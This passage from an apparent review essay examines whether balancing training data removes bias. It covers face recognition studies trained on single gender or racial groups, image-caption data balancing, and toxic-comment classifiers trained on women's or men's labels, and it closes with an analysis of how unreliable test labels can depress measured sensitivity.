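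Balancing a feature's counts may not be enough to remove its influence. In a second version of the model, each feature's strength varies from image to image, and the background's influence depends on its total strength in the matching images minus its total strength in the others. If backgrounds are sharper or more typical in the matching images, some influence remains even at α = 1/2.

Fazla and Hashemi also propose a method for when the spurious feature is unknown. They train one model to learn whatever is easiest and another to learn what the first missed, then use both to choose informative training images. They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. Training on a tenth of the images, chosen this way, improved accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by 11.33% over a standard model. The method may not work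 as well on COCO, which has many weaker spurious features rather than one dominant one.

### Training a face recognition system on women only

A typical face recognition system gives two photographs a similarity score and accepts them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold to give a fixed false match rate, which is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts. They then report the sensitivity, which is the share of same-person pairs that it accepts.

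Several studies have trained face recognition systems on photographs of only one group. These studies are the closest parallel to the toxic-comment classifiers trained only on women's labels, although the groups here are the people photographed, not the people who labeled the data, and the labels are identities, not opinions.

Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, used 102,942 police photographs from Florida. They trained the same algorithm separately on about 8,000 women, on about 8,000 men, and on 4,000 of each. For comparison, they tested methods that involve no training, including one that uses a fixed formula to describe the texture of small patches of the face. The table shows sensitivity at a false match rate of 0.1%.

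| Training data | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| Men only | 69.0% | 86.3% |
| Equal numbers of both | 73.0% | 86.2% |
| None (fixed texture formula) | 54.4% | 74.0% |

The system trained only on women was 13.5 percentage points better at recognising men. It was also slightly worse at recognising women than the system trained on both.

Klare and colleagues conclude that women's faces are inherently harder to recognise, because recognition is less accurate for women even when no training data is used. They found that photographs of the same woman differed more from each other than photographs of the same man did, perhaps because of makeup. Image size is an unlikely cause, because the average distance between the eyes was 108 pixels for women and 110 for men.

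The comparison with untrained methods is a good way to rule out unbalanced training data as the only cause. But the designers of a fixed formula choose which details of a face it records, and that choice can also favour some faces over others. The result shows that women were harder to recognise from those details in those photographs, not that their faces are inherently harder to tell apart. A second formula, based on different details, also did worse on women, so the problem was not limited to one choice of details.

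Training on a single racial group had more of the expected effect. Sensitivity for Black people rose from 78.4% with balanced data to 80.2% with only Black faces, almost as high as the same system's 81.0% for white people. Training on only white faces gave 75.4% for Black people and 84.5% for white people.

### Gender balance in deep networks

*How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, 2020) repeated the comparison with 42 deep networks, one for each combination of two large collections of training photographs, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. The balanced datasets had as many women as men, and as many images of women as of men. Networks trained on the largest balanced datasets were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was a tie in which the network failed almost completely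 for both men and women.

The next table gives the sensitivity for men, then for women, at a false match rate of 0.001%. The results come from the best combination of photographs and loss function, with training sets of equal size.

| Test photographs | Women only | 75% women | Equal numbers | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people, controlled conditions | 90.9%, 97.7% | 98.6%, 97.6% | 99.2%, 97.5% | 99.5%, 94.9% |
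| African Americans, controlled conditions | 94.8%, 98.4% | 99.4%, 98.9% | 99.7%, 98.4% | 99.8%, 97.9% |
| Celebrities, from the web | 35.4%, 19.4% | 38.2%, 24.2% | 51.7%, 27.2% | 38.8%, 20.4% |

When tested on controlled photographs, the network trained only on women did better on women than on men, a reversal that the older study did not find. It still did much better on men when tested on photographs and video from the web, although it had trained on no images of men. Which group a network does better on can therefore depend on the test as well as the training data.

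A mix with 75% women gave the smallest gap between men and women on all the test sets, including one on which every mix scored above 99%. But the gap shrank mainly because the network became less accurate for men. Accuracy for women hardly improved on the controlled photographs, and on the web images accuracy fell for both men and women.

Accuracy for men was highest with all-male training data in 20 of the 24 combinations of training data, loss function and test. Accuracy for women was highest with all-female data in only 6, so the networks often learned something about recognising women from photographs of men. With two of the three loss functions, separate models for men and women were also less accurate on average than a shared model. Albiero and colleagues trained one network for each combination, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

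The effect of balancing also depended on the loss function. With a standard loss, removing men from the training data until the genders were equal in number improved accuracy for both on every test. With the most accurate loss, the full, mostly male dataset gave better results for both genders than the balanced one in six of eight cases.

### Training on one racial group

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained networks on one racial category at a time, using a dataset with 7,000 people in each of four categories. They then tested each network on 6,000 pairs of photographs from every category. The table shows the share of pairs that the best of their four methods judged correctly, averaged over five runs.

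| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

A network trained on African or Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better than one trained on Asian faces did. The same was true of Indian faces, and both results held for all four methods.

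The training photographs differed in framing as well as race, so this result may not mean that some groups' faces are better training material. Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the image than African and Caucasian faces in the training data, while all four groups had similar proportions in the test data. The two groups whose own photographs worked poorly as training data were therefore the two whose training photographs least resembled the test photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues mention this mismatch as a possible contributing factor, and their experiment can't separate its effect from that of race.

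Gwilliam and colleagues also trained networks on 89 different mixes of the four groups, always with 5,000 people and 18 images of each person. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 74.8% and a variance between the groups of 13.5. With 30% African faces and equal shares of the rest, average accuracy was the same and the variance fell to 8.2. They conclude that a skewed dataset can be fairer than a balanced one.

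I'm not convinced by this comparison. Of the 22 mixes closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the equal mix, including several with extra Caucasian faces, the group that already had the highest accuracy. Since almost any small change appears to help, the equal mix's variance was probably high by chance. The broader finding, that equal shares did not produce equal accuracy, is much more secure, because the gap between Caucasian and African faces was 9 percentage points.

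In another experiment, they started with 10 images each of 2,500 people per category, then added 12,500 images to one category, either 5 more of each existing person or 10 each of 1,250 new people. With one exception, adding images of existing people improved accuracy much more. Two datasets can therefore have the same number of images from a group but not be equally useful for learning to recognise its members.

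### What a balanced face dataset should equalise

The most common explanations for the remaining gaps are differences in hairstyle, makeup, lighting, image quality and how much of the face is visible. *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* describes an earlier study, *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), that controlled for makeup, hair over the forehead, head pose and expression. Men's photographs were still easier to match than women's. The earlier study also tried balanced training data, and the gap on high-quality photographs shrank but did not disappear.

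Wu and Bowyer (2023) argue in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* that existing face recognition test sets equalise the wrong things. They drew samples of 200, 100 and 50 people from each group and found no significant difference in the distributions of similarity scores. The number of people in a test set therefore hardly matters for comparing pairs of photographs. Lighting, pose and image quality matter, but the widely used "balanced" sets do not control them.

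Wu and Bowyer built an alternative dataset from a large public collection by keeping only bright, sharp, front-facing images and removing many labeled with the wrong person's name. Its groups are deliberately unequal in size, with 45,642 images of white men and 6,190 of Black women. They compared it with an older balanced set from the same collection, using thresholds based on white men. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times that for white men in the older set and 16 times in the new one. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 36 to 30. Poor or inconsistent images and wrong names could therefore account for much of the disadvantage for Asian women but little of it for Black women.

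Controlling for visible skin had similarly mixed effects. Men generally show more of their faces, partly because of hairstyles, though the software also counts beards as skin. Wu and Bowyer selected pairs of images with closely matching face areas, which reduced the gender gap in scores for photographs of the same person by 24% on average. The gap shrank by 45% for Asian faces but grew slightly for Indian faces. When they also removed men with facial hair, the gap for Black faces grew to more than twice its original size, apparently because variation in men's beards had been hiding part of it.

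No single feature of the photographs explains all the gaps, and equalising one can expose the effect of another. The model may also contribute to the gaps. On the new test set, one method recognised 81.2% of Asian women and 93.0% of Asian men with a 50-layer network. With 100 layers and the same training data, it recognised 90.0% and 96.8%, so the gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to 7.

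### Searching for fairer architectures

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of model architecture and training settings more systematically. They trained 29 architectures on gender-balanced subsets of two face datasets, varying the loss function, optimiser and learning rate across 355 training runs.

For every test photograph, they counted how many photographs of other people the network placed closer to it than a photograph of the same person. A count of zero means the network identified the person correctly. The rank disparity is the absolute difference between the average counts for men and women.

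Architectures with similar error rates had quite different disparities. Among reasonably accurate models, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on one collection and 0.29 on the other, so choosing the most accurate model did not reliably give a fair one.

The researchers then searched automatically for designs that were both accurate and fair. They started from an architecture that had done well on both collections and varied three operations in its repeating block, with nine choices for each, giving 729 possible designs. The search also adjusted the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the new designs had error rates of 3% to 4%. For every existing model with an error rate below 10%, at least one new design was better on accuracy, disparity or both, and worse on neither.

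Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. Their experiment does show that the learner affects the gap, because the gap changed while the data stayed the same. It doesn't show that the data were equally informative about men and women. If women's photographs were harder to identify, for instance because of hair or makeup, some architectures might be less affected than others. A search through hundreds of configurations can also select configurations that did well by chance. The researchers reduced that risk by retraining the selected models three times and testing them on separate data, though some of the existing models varied widely between runs.

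Gwilliam and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from Dooley and colleagues, that data are clearly the determining factor. The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Gwilliam and colleagues changed the training faces completely, from one racial category to another, but used the same 50-layer network with four loss functions. Dooley and colleagues kept the data balanced and changed the network. Neither study can show whether the data or the network has more influence in general.

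### Balancing images and text

Many current image models use a method called CLIP to learn from pairs of images and captions from the web. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing on this kind of data. It distinguishes representation bias, a general tendency to favour one gender, from association bias, a link between gender and something else, such as an occupation. It proposes an algorithm that balances the data to reduce both.

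Further training on balanced data worked well against representation bias but less well against association bias. Balancing also tended to improve image classification but make the models worse at matching images with captions. Better data and a better model seemed to reduce that decline. With a newer model and filtered data, balancing raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five results from 86% to 87%.

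## The toxic-comment experiment: training on women's labels only

Binns and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments using only women's judgments, only men's judgments or an equal mix, then measured how well each classifier matched women's and men's judgments of new comments. All the classifiers matched men's judgments better, including those trained only on women's.

### How the experiment worked

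The comments came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A research project called Wikipedia Detox had paid workers on Crowdflower, an online platform for small tasks, to rate about 100,000 of them. Ten workers rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic", which meant a hateful or aggressive comment very likely to make the reader leave a discussion.

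Women made up 28.6% of the workers and men 55.6%. The rest gave another answer or none, and Binns and colleagues left them out. The researchers also left out comments that had not been rated by at least one woman and one man.

Most of the remaining comments still had more ratings from men. To even this out, the researchers averaged ten random draws from the women's ratings of each comment, putting each rating back before the next draw. They did the same with the men's ratings and with a balanced mix. Suppose six men and three women rated a comment. Ten draws from each group would typically include about five of the men and all three women, most of the women several times. Each label therefore averages the same number of ratings, but the number of people behind those ratings can still differ.

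The researchers repeated the draws to get ten training sets of each kind, thirty in all. They trained a logistic regression on each set, using counts of up to 10,000 words and two-word phrases as features and giving less weight to terms found in most comments. As a check, they trained the same kind of model on the original labels, and it reached an AUC of 91.4%. The best model from the dataset's creators had reached 96%, so the simple method worked reasonably well.

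### Whose labels the classifiers matched

The first table gives the average sensitivity for each combination of training and test labels.

| Training labels | Women's test labels | Men's test labels | Mixed test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 42.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| Men's | 42.0% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| Mixed | 45.2% | 49.8% | 54.6% |

The second gives the average specificity.

| Training labels | Women's test labels | Men's test labels | Mixed test labels |
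|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| Men's | 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Mixed | 96.8% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The choice of test labels affected sensitivity far more than the choice of training labels did. Replacing men's training labels with women's raised sensitivity by 0.7 percentage points on women's test labels and 0.3 points on men's. Replacing women's test labels with men's raised it by 4.0 to 4.6 points, whichever labels the classifier had trained on. Specificity hardly differed between the two groups' labels.

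Mixing the training labels raised sensitivity for both groups but did not close the gap, which was 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for women-trained classifiers and 4.4 for men-trained ones. If women consider 100 out of every 1,000 comments toxic, the mixed classifiers would catch about 2.5 more of those 100 than the women-trained ones, but would also wrongly flag about 4.5 more of the other 900.

Binns and colleagues describe both kinds of single-gender classifier as potentially "unfair" to women because they produce more false positives when tested against women's judgments, meaning that they more often flag comments women find acceptable. The tables show only a tiny difference in that direction. The women-trained classifiers wrongly flag 27 of every 1,000 comments that women consider harmless, compared with 26 for men. The difference in missed toxic comments is much larger. The same classifiers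 miss 573 of every 1,000 comments that women consider toxic, compared with 533 for men.

Binns and colleagues advise platforms that want diverse participation to consider what drives an under-represented group away. They recommend reducing false positives if the cause is over-zealous censorship, and reducing missed positives if it is exposure to offensive comments. In their results, missed positives appear to be the main problem for women, which would call for stricter moderation.

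The paper probably also reverses the direction of a related difference. Women's average scores were 0.043 lower than men's, and Binns and colleagues conclude that women found the comments less toxic. But the dataset's scale runs from −2 for very toxic to +2 for very healthy, so a lower score means a more toxic comment unless the researchers had reversed the scale. In *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, Excell and Al Moubayed (2021) found nearly the same difference in the same dataset, 0.048, and also found that women had labelled 1.72% more comments as toxic than men had.

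### Similar word weights and limited claims

Binns and colleagues averaged the weights of the ten women-trained classifiers and of the ten men-trained ones, and found that the two lists of terms most strongly linked to toxicity overlapped heavily. The lists consisted mostly of swear words, slurs and insults such as "idiot" and "pathetic", but also included "sockpuppet", Wikipedia's word for a second account that someone uses deceptively. The most offensive terms tended to have larger weights in the men-trained classifiers. Few terms had larger weights in the women-trained ones, and those differences were small. Even so, the men-trained classifiers were slightly less sensitive on every set of test labels.

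Binns and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of a method. They chose gender because they could draw large, equal samples of ratings more easily than with age or education. They say they do not aim to draw general conclusions about gender and offence, and they do not conclude that automated moderation is "sexist". They expect other divisions, such as the one between liberal and conservative users, to matter more on many platforms.

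A platform that knows who rated its test comments can compare one classifier's predictions with several groups' labels. If it knows only who rated the training comments, it can train a classifier on each group's labels and compare the classifiers on one relevant test set. In this experiment, the second comparison alone would have missed the main finding, because the classifiers trained on women's and men's labels performed almost identically on any one set of test labels.

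Binns and colleagues also argue that no moderation classifier can be neutral, because people legitimately disagree about what is acceptable. They add that no formula can settle how far a classifier should reflect each viewpoint. This is reasonable, but it makes "unfair to women" hard to interpret. A gap in sensitivity shows that a classifier reproduces one group's labels less well, but whether that harms the group depends on what its members want from moderation.

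### Testing the result on Wikipedia comments again

Excell and Al Moubayed repeated the comparison with BERT, a pretrained language model. They used equal numbers of women's and men's labels, half of them toxic. They left out the middle rating, "neither", which made their task easier than the original. The table gives the average sensitivity over five runs, except for the model trained on both groups' labels, which they ran once.

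| Training labels | Men's test labels | Women's test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| Women's | 85.3% | 79.9% |
| Both | 85.2% | 76.9% |
| Men's, without offensive words | 81.4% | 75.0% |
| Women's, without offensive words | 82.2% | 76.6% |

The original pattern appeared again with a much stronger model. Every version matched men's labels better than women's, by 5 to 8 points, and the model trained on women's labels was more sensitive than the one trained on men's when tested against either group's labels. Training on both groups' labels produced the widest gap, although a single run is weak evidence for that.

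For the last two rows, the researchers removed every word on a blacklist of offensive terms from both the training and test comments. The gap remained at about six points, so those words cannot be its only cause.

The 55.5% reduction in bias given in the paper's abstract does not contradict this conclusion, because it comes from removing offensive words from the training data of a different model. That model guessed a rater's gender from a comment the rater had labelled toxic. Women and men had each supplied half of these labels, but the model attributed 67.7% of them to men. It associated offensive words with male raters, although women and men were about equally likely to have labelled the comments that contained many such words. Removing the words reduced the skew in the model's guesses by 55.5%, but did not have a comparable effect on the toxicity classifiers.

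Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) did not find the gap when they studied a closely related judgment in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*. They used another part of the Wikipedia Detox data, in which workers had marked whether a comment contained a personal attack. They kept only comments that at least six people in each group had rated, so no group's label depended on one or two raters. They then trained 20 classifiers per group using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each cell in the table gives the average F1 score on the first group's labels, then on the second group's.

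| Groups of raters | Trained on first group | Trained on second group | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 85.0, 85.5 | 84.6, 85.9 | 85.6, 86.2 |
| Native, non-native English speakers | 81.4, 81.8 | 76.8, 78.6 | 78.3, 77.8 |
| Under 30, over 30 | 85.3, 83.3 | 85.8, 87.0 | 86.0, 86.0 |
| Up to high school, further education | 88.5, 86.1 | 83.9, 83.0 | 84.7, 83.6 |

All three kinds of gender classifier matched women's labels slightly better. Classifiers trained on men's labels did not differ significantly from those trained on women's (p = 0.83). Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the original one because the tasks differ. Whether a comment attacks someone may be a more factual matter than whether it would drive a reader away. The requirement of six raters may also explain the different result, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

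In the other comparisons, the classifiers did differ significantly. Age came closest to the expected pattern, in which classifiers best match the raters whose labels they were trained on. Education did not follow this pattern. Every classifier matched the less educated raters' labels better, and the one that best matched the more educated raters was trained on the less educated raters' labels. Unlike in the gender experiment, the choice of training labels mattered more than the choice of test labels. For education, the training labels changed the score by about 3 to 5 points and the test labels by about 1 to 2.

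### Judgments about fair treatment

A classifier can match one group's judgments better on tasks other than detecting offensive language. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people in the United States whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one of two similar comments but not the other. The comments in each pair mentioned different groups, such as Muslims and Lutherans. Each person judged 20 pairs and reported their gender, race, age and politics. The study used 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed.

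Those pairs were so contentious that classifiers trained on them alone did little better than chance. The researchers therefore added pairs from an older dataset. Most of the older labels recorded raters' guesses about what the average American would say rather than their own opinions, so the classifiers in the experiment learned only such guesses.

The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. As before, each cell lists the score on the first group's labels and then on the second's.

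| Groups of raters | Trained on first group | Trained on second group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 62.0%, 60.7% | 62.7%, 59.8% | 63.4%, 60.4% |
| Non-White, White | 55.6%, 58.1% | 58.4%, 66.5% | 57.4%, 64.5% |
| Under 38, 38 or over | 60.5%, 62.9% | 55.0%, 59.1% | 60.0%, 66.0% |

In each row, all three kinds of classifier matched the same group's labels better. Classifiers trained on non-White raters' labels scored 55.6% on those raters' labels and 58.1% on White raters'. For gender, classifiers matched women's labels slightly better, the opposite of the toxic-comment result. Classifiers matched political independents' labels better than those of Democrats or Republicans, whichever political group's labels they were trained on.

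The gaps between test groups are more reliable than the differences between training groups. About two thirds of the raters were White, so the classifiers trained on White raters' labels had more data, which could explain why they did better even on non-White raters' labels. Unequal training sets can't explain why a single classifier matches one test group's labels better than another's. A cut-off that happens to suit one group can't explain it either, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each test group separately. Agis Lerner and colleagues compared the groups on several other factors, including how much raters within each group disagreed, and found that no single one explained the gaps.

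Raters were guessing what the average American would think, which limits what the gaps mean. A classifier that matches White raters better here is matching their guesses, which may differ from their own views. Raters over 67 gave the same answer for themselves as for the average American 90% of the time, but LGBTQ+ raters did so only 73% of the time. Raters aged 38 or over were less likely than younger raters to accept unequal treatment of the two comments, but more likely to expect the average American to accept it.

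### Giving every group equal weight

In the Wikipedia experiments, combining equal numbers of women's and men's labels did not close the gap in sensitivity. Agis Lerner and colleagues tried another way to give groups equal weight. They trained nine sets of classifiers, one each for women, men, non-White raters, White raters, the two age groups and the three political groups, and had them vote on each pair, so a group with few raters has as much influence as one with many. The alternative was a single classifier trained on everyone's labels, which gives each label equal weight and so favours large groups.

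| Test labels | Single classifier | Group-weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2% | 66.1% |
| Men | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| Non-White | 56.5% | 60.5% |
| White | 63.0% | 68.4% |
| Under 38 | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 38 or over | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| Democrat | 57.7% | 61.4% |
| Independent | 66.0% | 70.6% |
| Republican | 61.7% | 63.1% |

The ensemble improved the match for every group except the under-38s. The researchers also divided raters by all four characteristics at once, which produced 24 smaller groups. The ensemble was significantly better for nine of these groups and significantly worse for none. In the smallest group, which had only five people (non-White Republican women aged 38 or over), the score rose from 44.7% to 54.8%. The single classifier did slightly better for five groups, all made up of people under 38.

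This is a useful improvement in accuracy, but it did not make the results more equal. The gap between White and non-White raters grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points, and the gap between the age groups almost doubled, from 5.5 to 10.4 points. The gap between women and men stayed at about 2 points.

The improvement may come from combining classifiers rather than from equal weighting. Several classifiers often do better than one because their mistakes partly cancel out. The ensemble also improved the match for large groups, such as White Democratic women aged 38 or over, which would be surprising if its main effect were to give small groups more influence. Comparing it with nine classifiers trained on randomly chosen raters would be fairer and would show how much of the gain comes from voting alone.

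### Choosing raters for their identity

Another approach is to choose raters from the groups that comments are about. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues recruited three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Every pool rated the same 25,500 news-site comments, with five ratings per comment. The pools gave similar ratings overall, and the African American pool and the third pool did not differ significantly in how often they called comments toxic. But on about one comment in eight, each identity-based pool's average rating differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These disagreements went in both directions. Of the comments involved, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages were the same.

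The researchers then trained a BERT model on each pool's labels and tested each model on three existing benchmarks, including HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors. The table gives the AUC scores.

| Test set | Neither | LGBTQ | African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| HateCheck | 74.6% | 79.2% | 70.9% |
| News-site comments | 90.3% | 86.9% | 91.4% |

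The choice of raters clearly affected the models, although no pool's labels worked best on every benchmark. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best on HateCheck and worst on news-site comments. But the benchmarks had their own labels, so the experiment did not measure which pool's judgments each model matched best, and it can't confirm or refute the finding about women's and men's labels. Goyal and colleagues make a related criticism, that different models might score best if raters from the affected communities relabelled the benchmarks.

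In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did. Adding more raters from a targeted group could therefore make a classifier stricter or more lenient, depending on the group.

### Language models as classifiers

Newer studies skip training and ask a general-purpose language model to label each comment. The model has not trained on one gender's ratings for the task, but its labels may still match one group's ratings more closely than another's. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model labelled every text three times, with the instructions worded differently each time.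 One of the four datasets was a sample of 2,095 comments from the Wikipedia toxicity data that Binns and colleagues used.

On the Wikipedia comments, the language models' ratings matched men's more closely than women's, as the word-count classifiers' had. On a second toxicity dataset and on ratings of politeness in emails, they tended to match women's more closely. On a dataset of offensive comments, GPT-4o mini's ratings also matched women's more closely, while the other two models showed no significant difference. Within a dataset, all three models' ratings were generally closer to those of the same group. Brown and colleagues say this suggests that the differences come more from the data and the raters than from the models.

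The differences were also small. In the regression results, the probability that a model agreed with a given group always lay between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human raters about a text predicted the model's agreement with a rater far better than the rater's gender, race or education did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use language models to label data. That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports, since they tested only three models and only on English texts. A small average difference can also hide larger ones on comments about a particular group.

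*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), by Alipour, Sen and colleagues, also found no consistent effect of gender. They compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human labels from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. The models were closer to women's labels in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. In one of the four, the direction of the difference changed between random samples of the ratings.

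Race had a more consistent effect. In all five datasets, the models' labels correlated more strongly with White raters' average labels than with Black raters'. For GPT-4o mini, the difference in correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.25. Black raters made up 13% or less of the raters in four of the datasets, so some of this difference may arise because their averages were based on fewer ratings. Gender and ethnicity together explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether a model gave the same label as a rater. This rose to about 21% when the analysis also included how difficult a text was to label, how readily the rater took offence and how closely the rater agreed with their own group.

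All these studies measure correctness by a rater's judgment of someone else's words. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) questions that standard for the related task of recognising emotions in text. Benchmarks for this task almost always use labels from outside raters rather than from the people who felt the emotions. If the raters misread one gender's writing more often, a classifier could match their labels well and still be less accurate for that gender. The paper groups people by the gender of the writer, and it reports a gap that disadvantages men.

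## Whether the toxic-comment result shows inductive bias

The classifiers that Binns and colleagues trained only on women's labels matched men's labels better than women's. The learner itself may favour men's judgments, since it saw no labels from men. But the gap could also appear with a learner that favours neither group, if the test labels were less reliable for women. The argument that balanced data leads to balanced predictions depends on the test measuring errors equally well for both groups.

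### The steps of the inference

Each group has a collective judgment of a comment, meaning the average rating that a very large number of its members would give. A test label is an estimate of that judgment based on a few people. With this distinction, the inference from the result to inductive bias has four premises:

1. The training labels came only from women, so they could not have taught the classifier to prefer men's judgments.
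2. The gap is lasting and would appear again with another classifier or another sample of raters.
3. Women's test labels record women's collective judgment as reliably as men's test labels record men's.
4. Women and men draw the line between toxic and harmless comments in the same place, so the comments they call toxic are equally easy to detect.

If all four hold, the learner is the most likely source of the gap.

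The first premise is true, and it rules out an explanation that Excell and Al Moubayed suggest. They expect models to reflect men's opinions because men agree with each other more and are therefore more likely to hold the majority view. That could happen when a model trains on everyone's ratings, but a classifier trained only on women's labels has no ratings from men in its training data.

The second premise has partial support. Excell and Al Moubayed found the gap again with BERT, but they used the same pool of raters, so they tested whether the gap depends on the classifier but not whether it depends on the raters. The third and fourth premises are the weakest.

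### What inductive bias would require

Logistic regression on word counts can learn that "idiot" usually signals a toxic comment, but it cannot represent most kinds of sarcasm or condescension. *Characterising and Mitigating Aggregation-Bias in Crowdsourced Toxicity Annotations* (Balayn, Mavridis and colleagues, 2018) quotes a comment from the Wikipedia data in which a user complains that some paragraphs "seem like they were written by 5 year olds". Readers disagree about whether it is toxic, and none of its words is an insult.

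Suppose that among 1,000 comments, 80 contain insults and both men and women call them toxic. Another 20 are condescending but contain no insults, and only women call those toxic. A word-count classifier trained on women's labels would learn to detect the insults but miss the condescension, so it would catch all 80 comments that men call toxic but only 80 of the 100 that women do. It would match men's labels better because it can learn only the judgments that both groups share.

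This could explain the real result only if women's judgments depend more than men's on features that word counts leave out. Women would also have to share those judgments, since reactions that vary at random from one woman to the next are noise. And a different kind of model would have to be able to learn the judgments from the text; otherwise, the cause would be missing information.

Some evidence suggests that men's toxicity ratings depend more on offensive words than women's do. In Excell and Al Moubayed's data, comments that men rated toxic contained on average 0.1 more offensive words than those that women rated toxic. For "very toxic" comments, the difference was 0.28. These differences are modest, since toxic comments contained 1.2 offensive words on average and very toxic ones 2.4. Offensive terms also tended to have larger weights in Binns and colleagues' classifiers when they were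 trained on men's labels. However, random errors in the training labels can also affect the weights. If some comments containing "idiot" are mislabeled, the word predicts the labels less reliably and gets a smaller weight. Noisier labels from women could therefore explain the smaller weights even if women and men react to words in the same way.

The results with BERT make the limits of word counts a less likely cause. BERT can use context, yet it still matched men's labels better than women's, even after Excell and Al Moubayed removed the offensive words. But BERT has its own inductive bias, so these results do not rule out inductive bias in general.

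### How closely the raters agreed

Binns and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same comment. Expected disagreement is what that average would be if someone shuffled the ratings among the comments at random. Alpha is 1 if raters agree on every comment, and about 0 if ratings of the same comment are no more alike than ratings of different comments.

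Alpha was 0.468 for women (95% confidence interval 0.457 to 0.478) and 0.494 for men (0.484 to 0.503). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is probably not due to chance in the sampling of comments. However, the difference is small, and both alpha values are low.

The number of raters matters more. Alpha describes individual ratings, but each label in the experiment was the mean of ten draws from a comment's raters. Most comments had fewer female raters than male raters. Suppose a comment has n raters from one group, whose ratings vary independently around the group's collective judgment with variance σ². The n raters may not be typical of their group, which adds σ²/n to the variance of the mean of ten draws with replacement. The draws may also pick some raters more often than others, which adds σ²(n − 1)/(10n).

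With three women as raters, the total variance is 0.33σ² + 0.07σ², or 0.40σ². With six men, it is 0.17σ² + 0.08σ², or 0.25σ². Ten draws from the three women are therefore only as reliable as single ratings from 2.5 independent women, and ten draws from the six men are only as reliable as single ratings from four independent men.

These variances can be combined with alpha. If alpha is based on squared differences, it is roughly the share of the variation in individual ratings that reflects real differences between comments. The corresponding share for a label is

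reliability = α / (α + (1 − α) · v)

where v is 0.40 or 0.25.

| Raters per comment | Alpha | Variance of the label's error | Reliability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three women | 0.468 | 0.40σ² | 69% |
| Six women | 0.468 | 0.25σ² | 78% |
| Six men | 0.494 | 0.25σ² | 80% |

Most of the difference in reliability comes from the number of raters. With six raters from each group, the difference would be about two percentage points.

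### How noisy test labels lower a classifier's score

Noise in test labels lowers measured sensitivity because some of the comments labelled toxic are not ones that the group as a whole would call toxic. A good classifier leaves most of those alone, and the test counts each one as a miss. If q is the share of a group's toxic labels that are right, s the classifier's true sensitivity and f its true false positive rate, then

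measured sensitivity = q · s + (1 − q) · f

Suppose a classifier has a true sensitivity of 0.52 and a false positive rate of 0.02 for both groups. If 80% of the toxic labels for women are correct, its measured sensitivity for women is 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.42. If 90% of the toxic labels for men are correct, its measured sensitivity for men is 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.47.

A small difference in errors can produce such a difference in q because toxic comments are rare. The invented counts below are for 1,000 comments, and each group would collectively call the same 100 of them toxic.

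| | Women's labels | Men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments labelled toxic | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless comments labelled toxic | 20 | 9 |
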